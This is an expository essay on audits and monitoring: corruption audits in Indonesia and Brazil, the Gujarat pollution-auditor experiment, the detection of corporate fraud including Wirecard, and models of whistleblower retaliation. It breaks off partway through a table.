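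Even so, the audits paid for themselves. Each cost $335, or about $500 once Olken added villagers' time and the economic cost of raising the tax, and it reduced theft by $468. Better roads also last longer, and including this, he estimated the net gain at about $245 a village. Auditing half of the villages might have been better value, if the first increases in the risk of an audit deter the most theft. But the experiment lasted for only one round of projects. Auditors who return every year may get to know officials well enough to take bribes from them, so Olken suggests rotating the auditors.

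### What the villagers could and couldn't do

Participation rose as intended. The invitations drew about 15 more people to each meeting, nearly all of them from outside the elite, and villagers returned about 140 completed comment forms per meeting. Both treatments made it more likely that a meeting would discuss a problem that might involve corruption. The forms also raised the likelihood of a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, by 1.5 percentage points, but such responses occurred at only 3% of meetings. Olken calculated that even if every extra response had eliminated corruption in its village, average missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

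The exception was wages, where invitations cut the missing share by about half. Olken attributes the contrast to free-riding, the same temptation to leave the work to others that congressional committees face. If a team steals $1,000 worth of rock in a village of 2,500 adults, each adult loses 40 cents, while anyone who publicly accuses the village head faces the quarrel alone. But a labourer who finds out that the team billed the programme for his unpaid work has a reason to come to the meeting and argue, because the natural remedy is to pay him. Unskilled labour made up only about a fifth of road spending, so even a 19-point fall in missing wages reduces the total missing share by less than four points.

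Olken has two pieces of evidence against the possibility that wages are just easier to observe than rock. Villagers' suspicions about a project tracked overcharging for materials but had almost no relation to missing wages, so they did not seem to know more about wages. The invitations also reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend. He calls this second result speculative because the teams chose whom to hire.

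The comment forms showed another weakness of outside monitors. In some villages, again chosen by lot, schoolchildren took the forms home. In others, neighbourhood heads, who were part of the village government, handed them out. Missing spending on the roads was about five to nine points lower when schools distributed the forms, depending on the calculation, though not every estimate was statistically significant. It did not fall when the neighbourhood heads distributed them, apparently because they gave the forms to villagers who were likely to comment favourably. Economists call this elite capture, meaning that the people a check is supposed to restrain get control of it.

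The answers support this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average project rating was 0.43 when the heads distributed the forms and 0.39 when the schools did, although more money was missing in the first group. Judging the two groups by the forms would have ranked them in the wrong order, so complaints are good evidence only if the agent had no say in who could make them.

Olken's conclusion is fairly narrow because he measured the effect of adding participation in villages that already held public meetings, which most government projects lack. He recommends that residents monitor programmes where each person has something of their own to lose, such as subsidised food or medical care, and that professional auditors monitor things everyone shares, such as roads. In Uganda, an information campaign about diverted school funds raised the share of their entitlement that schools received by 13%, which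 seems consistent with his recommendation. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan mention this case in their work on Brazil.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Village heads in Java seem to have feared how voters would respond to an audit, and a program in Brazil let researchers test whether voters do respond. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lot and auditing how they had spent federal money. It held the draws in public alongside the national lottery and invited the press and the political parties to watch, which made it hard to aim the audits at political opponents. About ten to fifteen auditors spent around ten days in each municipality examining accounts, inspecting public works and hearing residents' complaints. Their agency, the CGU, sent the report to prosecutors and the local legislature, posted a summary online and gave it to the media.

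In one of the findings that Ferraz and Finan describe in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, the municipality of São Francisco do Conde hired a firm to build about nine kilometres of road without calling for bids. Similar roads cost about 1 million reais. The firm, which had no construction experience, collected 5 million and paid a subcontractor 1.8 million to do the work. It later emerged that the firm had given the mayor and his family an apartment worth 600,000.

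A mayor in this system has two principals: the federal government, which provides the money, and the voters, who fill the office. The audits gave voters information that the federal government had collected. To measure the effect, Ferraz and Finan studied the October 2004 municipal elections in the 373 audited municipalities whose mayors could stand again. They compared the 205 municipalities audited before the vote with the 168 audited after it. Because the lottery had determined the timing, the two groups should have been alike except in what voters could know. In each audit report, they counted incidents of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated invoices, and nearly three-quarters of the municipalities had at least one.

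On average, publication made little difference. Re-election was 3.6 percentage points less likely after a published audit, well within the range of chance. But an average is misleading here, because a report can also be better than voters expected. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, where *v* is the number of violations in the report, publication changed the chance of re-election by about

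6.8 − 7.0*v* percentage points

A mayor with two violations lost about seven percentage points and one with three lost about fourteen, from a baseline of 43%. A mayor with none may have gained, and the effect turned negative at about one violation, which suggests that voters already assumed a little corruption. The estimate is sensitive to the exclusion of eleven municipalities with more than five violations. When they are included, the loss per violation falls to 3.8 points and is no longer statistically significant.

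Local radio made the effect much larger. In these small municipalities few people read newspapers, and television rarely carries local news, but 27% of the places in the sample had an AM station. Publishing a report of three violations cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points in places with one station, and by less than four in places with none. Publishing a clean report raised the chance by 17 points in places with one station. Newspapers and television ownership made no detectable difference.

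Radio stations were not randomly assigned, so towns with a station may differ in other ways that affect elections. Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in literacy, income, inequality, urbanisation and political competition, and the result held. They have no direct evidence that voters heard about the reports on the radio, but newspapers described candidates using them. In Viçosa, Alagoas, the mayor's challenger publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors.

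In this account, federal auditors gathered the evidence by inspecting financial records that broadcasters have no power to open, and radio stations carried it to people who could vote a mayor out. The broadcasters also stood to gain, since many Brazilian radio hosts have become political figures by taking up listeners' complaints. Reporters who find the evidence themselves matter more in cases of corporate fraud.

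### Did the mayors steal less afterwards?

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) tests whether audits reduce later corruption, which the removal of corrupt mayors doesn't show on its own. By February 2015 the lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. In later rounds, municipalities that had been audited before had about 8% less corruption than those being audited for the first time. This proportional reduction is much smaller than Olken's, which was about 30%. But Olken measured how officials responded to an audit they knew was coming, while the Brazilian mayors in both groups faced the same odds of a future audit.

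Past audits don't change the odds of being audited again, but Avis and colleagues argue that they still matter because mayors don't know how often the lottery will run in future and judge the risk from experience. If that is right, a neighbour's audit should also worry mayors who hear about it. In municipalities with local media, each additional audited neighbour did reduce corruption, by 7.5%.

The mayors seem to have feared the courts more than the voters. An audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' choices to the data and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to legal costs and much less to elections. The split depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a useful correction to the radio results, which measure how voters punish mayors but not how much the prospect of that punishment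 restrains them. The legal threat also has limits. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, a working paper on the same audits, Ferrali and Kim found that senior bureaucrats stayed in office even when the evidence of corruption was strong.

The 8% figure comes from the audit reports themselves, so it could reflect mayors learning to hide their thefts rather than stealing less. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it. Olken's evidence is more convincing on this point, because a village team could not alter the rock under its road before the engineers came.

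Two other experiments that Avis and colleagues discuss show how much the expected risk of an audit matters. In 2009 the CGU told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local procurement with waste or corruption fell by about 20% after the announcement. In Puerto Rico, where officials could foresee the timing of audits, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe found that reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

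### What a ruler gains from a free press

Brazil's federal government could publicise mayors' faults at little risk to itself, because the audits examined what mayors had done with federal money. A ruler whose own conduct is open to question has a harder choice about whether to allow such scrutiny. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, asked why some dictators tolerate newspapers they could close.

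One model treats a dictator as a principal who depends on bureaucrats to run the country but can't see how well they do it. Free media report on the results, so he can reward good officials and punish bad ones, which improves his government. He could rely on inspectors instead, but inspectors can collude with the officials they watch. However, he cannot have newspapers that expose only his subordinates. The public reads the same reports he does, and he may lose power if they make him look bad.

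Much simplified, let *B* be his gain from better-behaved officials, *r* the added risk that he loses power, and *V* what power is worth to him. He allows a free press if

*B* > *r* × *V*

If better officials are worth 10 to a ruler, and a free press adds a 5% risk of losing power worth 100, his expected loss is 5, so he tolerates the press. In a country with a great deal of oil, revenue comes in even if the bureaucracy is poor, so the gain from better officials might be only 4, while power might be worth 300. The expected loss is then 15, and he censors the press. The model therefore predicts less press freedom in countries with more oil, above all in dictatorships.

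Using data that follow many countries over time, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that media were less free where oil wealth was greater, and that the relation was stronger in non-democratic countries. They compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as geography or colonial history, and they allowed for changes in income, democracy and the size of government.

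The pattern fits other explanations as well as theirs. Oil money also pays for police and buys the loyalty of newspaper owners, and a ruler who has it may censor simply because he can afford to. National figures on oil and press freedom don't show whether any dictator learned of a bad official from a newspaper and dismissed him. Brazil's audits are better evidence that publicity changes how officials behave, but they don't show whether a government would welcome the same publicity about itself.

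## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and who pays them

The auditors in Java and Brazil worked for the government that had provided the money, so the villages and mayors they audited could not switch to other auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who reported their pollution to the regulator.

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories and sewers empty waste into the Kharicut irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The case led the Gujarat High Court to set up the audit scheme, which required outside audits of the types of plant most likely to pollute. The state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, already inspected plants itself, but it had about 20,000 to oversee and too few staff.

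### A market for lenient reports

Each plant had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm visited three times a year for about a day each time, sampled the smoke and waste water, and sent its report to the plant and the board. The safeguards required auditors to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

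Each plant chose its own auditor, so auditors could expect to lose clients by reporting violations and gain them by being lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs of this in audit prices. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000, or about $200. Sampling a textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who did this at the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped at least some measurements.

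Honest auditors had trouble competing. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their evaluation for 3ie, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported that several of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The board did little with the reports because it didn't believe them. Dyestuff manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board never followed them up. The court refused and told the board not to let the data go unused, according to *Need Tally*, a CAIN India news report on the order.

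### What the experiment changed

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the board on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine-tenths of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

A plant in the reformed system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. It could not choose a lenient one or dismiss one who reported a violation. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool the researchers had raised for the study, enough to cover full sampling and leave a modest profit.

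A flat fee gives the auditor no reason to please the plant, but it also gives him no reason to inspect it carefully, as with Will's consultants. He could take the 45,000, invent the readings, and save about 26,000 in travel and laboratory costs.

Backchecks were meant to prevent this. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the sampling points, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for this work. The staff came unannounced, but the auditors knew the chance of a backcheck. This made the checks part of the treatment, unlike the surprise visits of Olken's engineers.

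In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They subtracted each backcheck reading from the auditor's reading, put the differences on a common scale and averaged them across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The gap between the top and bottom rates was 17,500, less than the 26,000 an auditor could save by inventing every reading, so by these figures the bonus alone would not have made honest work more profitable. Auditors must also have been motivated by conscience, or by fear of losing future assignments or their licences.

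### How a backcheck exposes a false reading

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose an auditor reports 140, just inside the limit. Ten days later, a college team does a backcheck at the same chimney and measures 260, which is 73% over the limit. If the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary, is 120, the auditor's reading is one standard deviation too low.

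One such pair does not prove that the auditor lied. Emissions vary from day to day, and plants knew the audit dates in advance, so a manager could have switched on the filters for the visit. Over many pairs, however, ordinary variation should put an honest auditor's readings above the backchecks about as often as below them, so averaging cancels most of the chance differences and reveals any habit of reporting low.

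Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same colleges to backcheck plants in the original system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the board. The auditors had reported 73% of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit (112.5 to 150), but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. The auditors had reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the backchecks found 59%.

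The backcheck readings did not bunch below the limit as the audit readings did, which rules out two innocent explanations, that plants cleaned up just enough to comply and that the regulator set the limit where most plants already were. Plants switching on filters for the audit day can't explain most of the gap between the two sets of readings either, because plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates and the gap there was much smaller.

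The backchecks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had. An auditor bribed to hide pollution would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, but one who never took the sample might report a number slightly under 150 for every plant.

### More honest reports, less pollution

The pattern held across the eight air and water pollutants that the researchers compared. In the original system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, but the backchecks found that only 56% were, and about 29% of the reports falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

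| | Plant hires its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, in backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between audit and backcheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Some false reporting continued, as the first two rows show. About 30% of plants in each group also filed no audit in a typical year, and the most polluting plants may have been the least likely to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to account for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't, the fall in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

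In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants randomly assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better training would have done little to improve the original system.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers sampled emissions at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed reports, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed system. J-PAL's case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the fall as 28%. The fall was mostly in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

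The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This matches how the board punished violations. A plant slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported its emissions accurately. When the board's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

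A few extremely dirty plants in the original system also affect the size of the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the average fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had records of violations and high readings on other occasions. That argument is reasonable, but the size of the fall is still less certain than the improvement in the auditors' reports.

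In a parallel experiment, retired board staff made extra visits to randomly chosen plants, raising inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Citations more than doubled, but in the preliminary analysis, pollution fell by only 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the board already knew about many of the worst plants, and that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of sanctions. The estimated effects of honest audits and extra inspections are both too imprecise to establish that the audits work better.

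### Which part did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random auditor assignment, central payment and backchecks, because every plant in the reformed system got all three and the sample was too small to test each one alone.

The parts of the reform probably need each other. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment without a set fee might leave auditors unable to afford the sampling. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe an auditor it had not chosen, or the auditor could skip the visit.

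The bonus's effect is easier to isolate because the bonus began a year later. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, which suggests that the bonus made them more accurate. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for the reformed group at the start of 2010. The evidence that backchecks mattered by themselves is weaker. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at plants in the original system after the surprise visits to those plants.

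Higher income alone can't explain the results, because an audit firm working in both groups had the extra money at every plant it visited but reported more truthfully only at some. The higher fee may still have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the board struck them off.

### What it cost

Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost of doing the audits properly at about $400 per plant per year, and the backchecks at $180. In their published paper, they compared total costs of around $1,300 per plant with benefits of about $7,300.

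The benefit figure is uncertain. India had no good estimates of what these pollutants cost society, so the researchers used the pollution charges that China and Colombia levied. They also had only rough data on what plants spent to clean up. More than 60% of the benefit comes from lower particle emissions, although the fall in air pollutants as a group was not statistically significant. The researchers call the calculation tentative and, in the report for 3ie, say they cannot rule out that the reform left society no better off. The accuracy of the audit reports is a stronger argument for the reform, because a regulator needs accurate reports however the harm from pollution is valued.

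### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board's leaders approved set fees, backchecks and random assignment of auditors. The High Court had created the scheme, so it also had to approve the changes, which took effect only in January 2015. New software then began assigning auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials could choose who audited a plant.

Accounts differ on how the auditors are paid. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the state began paying all of them centrally. J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed cost for their audits, which could mean that plants still pay auditors directly. With random assignment and a fixed price, direct payment gives the plant much less leverage than before, but it makes a side payment easier to arrange.

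The backchecks had still not begun in 2019. 3ie found that officials were reading the audit reports in the office instead of sending anyone to measure again. A former official said the board had taken up only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. None of the officials explained the delay, but 3ie thinks shortages of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed.

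Omitting backchecks is a serious problem because an official reading a report can spot a missing page or an implausible number, but not a plausible false reading, such as 140 for a chimney that emits 260. Without backchecks, the board also can't calculate an accuracy bonus or tell whether the reports are still as honest as they were during the experiment. Even backchecks might become less effective over time if the college staff began to collude with the auditors.

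Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat model but had not adopted it by 2019, and plants in those states were still certifying their own compliance. India published national rules on 29 August 2025, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors and bar them from projects in which they have financial, family or previous consulting ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

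Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that plants do not pay their auditors directly. Company accountants, credit-rating agencies and outside evaluators of AI systems can face the same conflict of interest when they are paid by those they assess. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects to a provision under which a government official's report overrides an auditor's whenever the two conflict. This settles the disagreement without a new measurement, even when the official is wrong.

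## How company fraud comes to light

Listed companies pay their external auditors, as Gujarat's plants did, but they also have employees and directors who monitor the company. These three groups see different evidence, and a fraud can get past all of them.

Internal auditors, who are usually employees, test whether the company's procedures work. They can look at nearly anything the company holds, including individual invoices, staff emails and the list of people who can approve a payment. Because they are there all year, they also learn which explanations sound odd. But managers have a say in the auditors' budgets and careers, so many companies let the head of internal audit report to the board as well as to management.

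External auditors, who work for an independent accounting firm, give an opinion on whether a company's yearly accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or lies big enough to matter to an investor. They test samples of transactions and ask banks and customers to confirm what the company claims. If a cashier steals $50,000 from a company with sales of $10 billion, the auditors can do their work properly and still miss the theft.

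The audit committee is a small group of directors who are not company managers. In the United States it appoints the external auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, also requires listed companies to give employees an anonymous way to report wrongdoing. The committee sees little raw evidence itself and mostly reads what managers, auditors and informants send. It can ask questions, but it may not know which ones to ask.

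### Buying off the internal auditor

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use auditors' reports to deal with a manager who knows more than they do. In the model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The paper shows that the best contract for the shareholders may involve sending in external auditors at random.

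A simplified illustration, with invented numbers, shows why occasional audits can be enough. An internal auditor finds something that would cost the manager a penalty of 50. If the auditor hides it, the manager saves the 50 and can pay him part of it as a bribe. But if an external audit exposes the deal, the manager pays the 50 after all, and the pair pay another 150 between them. Let *q* be the probability of an external audit. By hiding the finding, the pair can expect to gain

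50 × (1 − *q*) − 150 × *q* = 50 − 200*q*

The bribe doesn't affect their combined gain because it only moves money from one of them to the other. Together they expect to gain 30 when *q* is 10% and to lose 10 when it is 30%. Collusion is unprofitable once *q* is above 25%. If each external audit costs 20, auditing slightly more than one year in four costs about 5 a year on average. The shareholders can then believe their internal auditor in the other years too.

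Raising the manager's penalty makes collusion harder to prevent. With a penalty of 100 instead of 50, the pair gain 100 when nobody comes, and *q* has to exceed 40%. Kofman and Lawarree find the same effect in their full model, where the manager can offer a bigger bribe to avoid a heavier punishment. This adds to Stigler's two objections to heavy penalties.

The 25% threshold applies to the chance of exposure, so an external auditor who spots only one deal in five would not deter this pair even if she came every year. The external auditors in the model are also more honest than those in Gujarat were. Real external audits are not random either, since managers know when the auditors will arrive and often what they will ask for.

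### Who finds the big frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, then dropped smaller and foreign companies, cases that judges dismissed, and settlements below $3 million, which often indicate a frivolous suit. For each remaining case, they searched the press and found about 800 articles. They call the frauds alleged because the companies settled before any verdict.

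"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" credits each case to whoever first brought the fraud to light, who was often not the person who became famous for it. For Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press called Sherron Watkins, an employee, the whistleblower.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What it did for them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 82% of those who gave their names said they lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed |
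| Financial analysts | 14% | Less likely than similar analysts to suffer a demotion |
| Journalists | 13% | More likely than colleagues to find a better job |
| Auditors | 10% | More likely to lose the client than auditors who kept quiet |

Regulators outside the financial markets, such as those that oversee a single industry, exposed another 13%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job includes policing this kind of fraud, exposed 7%. Shareholders and law firms each exposed about 3%.

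Employees expose more frauds than any other group, mainly because they learn of them through their ordinary work, while a regulator or a lawyer has to go looking. Financial rewards also help. When a company defrauds the American government, a person who brings the evidence can claim 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. These rewards are more likely in health care, because the government pays for much of it, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, against 14% elsewhere. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's legal protection for whistleblowers made any difference.

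Journalists go after large frauds. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the share uncovered by the media rose from 13% to 24%.

Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds before the Enron and WorldCom scandals and 24% afterwards. By then, a new auditing standard had given them more responsibility for finding fraud, and the profession had just seen Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapse. Auditors still faced pressure from clients, but they could evidently find more fraud than they had been finding.

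### Who finds the ordinary ones

Most thefts from companies never lead to a shareholder lawsuit. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000.

Tips brought 43% of these frauds to light. Internal audit found 15%, and managers reviewing their staff's work found 13%. External auditors found no more than 3%, although 83% of the organisations had them. A loss of $104,000 is often too small to be material, so this low share isn't necessarily a failure. The frauds external auditors found were large, with a median loss above $300,000, and had typically gone on for 18 months, compared with 12 months for frauds revealed by tips.

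Employees sent 55% of the tips, which led to the discovery of nearly a quarter of all cases. Customers, suppliers, competitors and other outsiders sent another 34%, which accounted for roughly 15% of cases. Internal audit, which had full access to company files, detected about the same share.

ACFE also asked its members whom the organisation told once it knew of the fraud. They named management in 64% of cases, but the independent audit committee in only 13%, the external auditor in 9% and the media in 1%. Of the organisations that didn't go to the police or another enforcement agency, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

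Surprise audits are the survey's closest equivalent to Kofman and Lawarree's random audits. The median loss was $74,000 at organisations that used surprise audits and $149,000 at those that didn't. But organisations that use them are probably strict in other ways too, so the audits may explain only part of the difference.

### The frauds nobody finds

These percentages are shares of detected frauds, not detection rates. Suppose 300 employees steal from their employers and 100 are caught, 43 of them through tips. Tips then account for 43% of the known cases, but only 14% of the thieves were caught that way.

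The number of frauds a company catches doesn't show how many occurred. A company that catches eight of ten thieves reports the same total as one that catches eight of eighty. Better checking can also raise the total while theft falls, which is why Olken had engineers measure the roads in Java. The best monitor might catch no one, because people don't steal when they are sure they will be caught.

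To estimate what share of company fraud is detected, researchers need a group of companies in which nearly all the fraud came out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the clients of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. Enron was one of them, and when its accounts proved false that autumn, the others came under suspicion too. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine their accounts closely, and journalists and investors were looking for similar frauds.

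Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed everything. Under those assumptions, the normal detection rate is

share of other companies exposed ÷ share of Andersen's former clients exposed

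If old frauds had come out at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, for example, the normal detection rate would be one in three. That is also their best estimate from the real data, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Depending on the definition of fraud, the estimate ranges from 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. From the detection rate and the number of known cases, they estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

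The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including two statistical scores that accountants use to spot manipulated accounts, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The estimate also assumes that every fraud at Andersen's former clients came out, which is certainly too strong. If some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower than one in three. A new auditor could also have been overcautious and forced unnecessary corrections, which would make the estimate too low. This seems a bigger problem for estimates based on corrected accounts than for those based on securities fraud.

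### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of the country's largest listed firms, in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from business booked through partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which were supposed to process card payments on its behalf.

Wirecard's own staff raised the alarm early. In early 2018, finance employees in Singapore told Pav Gill, the company's senior lawyer for Asia, about forged documents. Gill started an inquiry and brought in an outside law firm, which found signs of forgery and false accounting that May. Jan Marsalek, the management board member responsible for the Asian business, then took over the matter. Gill left under pressure in September but kept copies of the files.

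The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015. It now had documents from inside the company, and on 30 January 2019 it reported the suspected forgeries in Singapore. Wirecard denied the story.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, acted mainly against Wirecard's critics. On 18 February 2019 it banned investors for two months from taking new short positions in Wirecard shares, which are bets that the price will fall. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and a number of traders for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020. BaFin did ask the private panel that reviewed German company accounts at the time to look at Wirecard's, but the panel had not finished when the company failed. BaFin directly supervised only the group's bank.

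On 15 October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal spreadsheets suggesting that much of the business with the Dubai partner was fictitious. Investors demanded an explanation, and Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business from 2016 to 2018 had been real, because it had not received the records it needed.

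Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had approved the company's accounts every year up to those for 2018. The *Financial Times* later reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied instead on papers and screenshots from the company and a trustee. In June 2020, while EY was working on the 2019 accounts, two banks in the Philippines told it that documents showing Wirecard's money there were false, and EY refused to sign the accounts.

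On 18 June Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and a week later it collapsed. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Kurier. EY, Wirecard's auditor, defended itself by saying that even a thorough audit can miss a fraud in which many people collude across several countries.

A bank's own reply about Wirecard's balance was enough to settle the Wirecard case. Like a backcheck in Gujarat, it was useful because the people being checked had no hand in producing it. EY, Wirecard's auditor, could have asked the bank at any time with Wirecard's authority, but it also depended on Wirecard for its fees. The *Financial Times* had no power to inspect anything, and banks don't discuss a client's balance with reporters, but its reporting mattered because it eventually led others to investigate.

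A Munich court has yet to decide who was responsible. Prosecutors accuse Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and others of inventing revenue for years so that the loss-making company could keep borrowing, according to finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). Braun denies this and says that the partner business was real and that a group around Marsalek, who has since fled, stole the proceeds. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no indication that the business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, going by the date in Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

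### When silence proves nothing

Gill lost his job over what he found, and other employees could see that the same might happen to them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies how the threat of retaliation keeps people quiet, and why that threat can be more effective when a company promises to act on every report.

Anonymity is the usual way to protect people who report wrongdoing, but it does little when few people could have known about it. If one of two police officers on patrol takes a bribe and an investigation follows, the officer who took it knows that his partner reported him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite experiments in which stronger guarantees of anonymity did not make people more willing to report.

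In one model, a manager decides whether to steal, and one employee sees what he does. She can report him or say nothing. The manager never sees her message, but he does see whether an investigation starts. If the company investigates every report and never investigates without one, he can tell whether she reported him. He can warn her beforehand that he will ruin her career if an investigation begins. She keeps quiet, no investigation begins, and he loses nothing by making the threat because he never has to carry it out.

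Investigating some managers whom nobody has reported weakens a manager's threat to punish employees who report fraud. An investigation then no longer proves that an employee reported him. The threat also becomes harder to maintain, because he will sometimes have to punish an employee who kept quiet or else show that he was bluffing.

In one of their examples, the manager gains 5 by stealing and loses 10 if the company investigates. The employee gains 4 from an investigation that she truthfully prompted, and 1 from one that began without her. He loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to her.

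Suppose the company investigates all reports and nothing else. A threat of slightly more than 4 units silences her, and he keeps his 5.

Now suppose the company investigates 60% of the managers whom employees report and 7% of the rest. To silence the employee, the manager must threaten her with a loss of about 4.4 units, because she might now suffer even if she says nothing. He would lose 88 by carrying out the threat, on top of the 10 he loses in the investigation. A 7% chance of losing 98 is an average loss of 6.9, which is more than the 5 he stole. If he lets her report him instead, he has a 60% chance of losing 10, an average loss of 6, which is also more than he stole.

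| What the company investigates | He steals and silences her | He steals and lets her report | What he does | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
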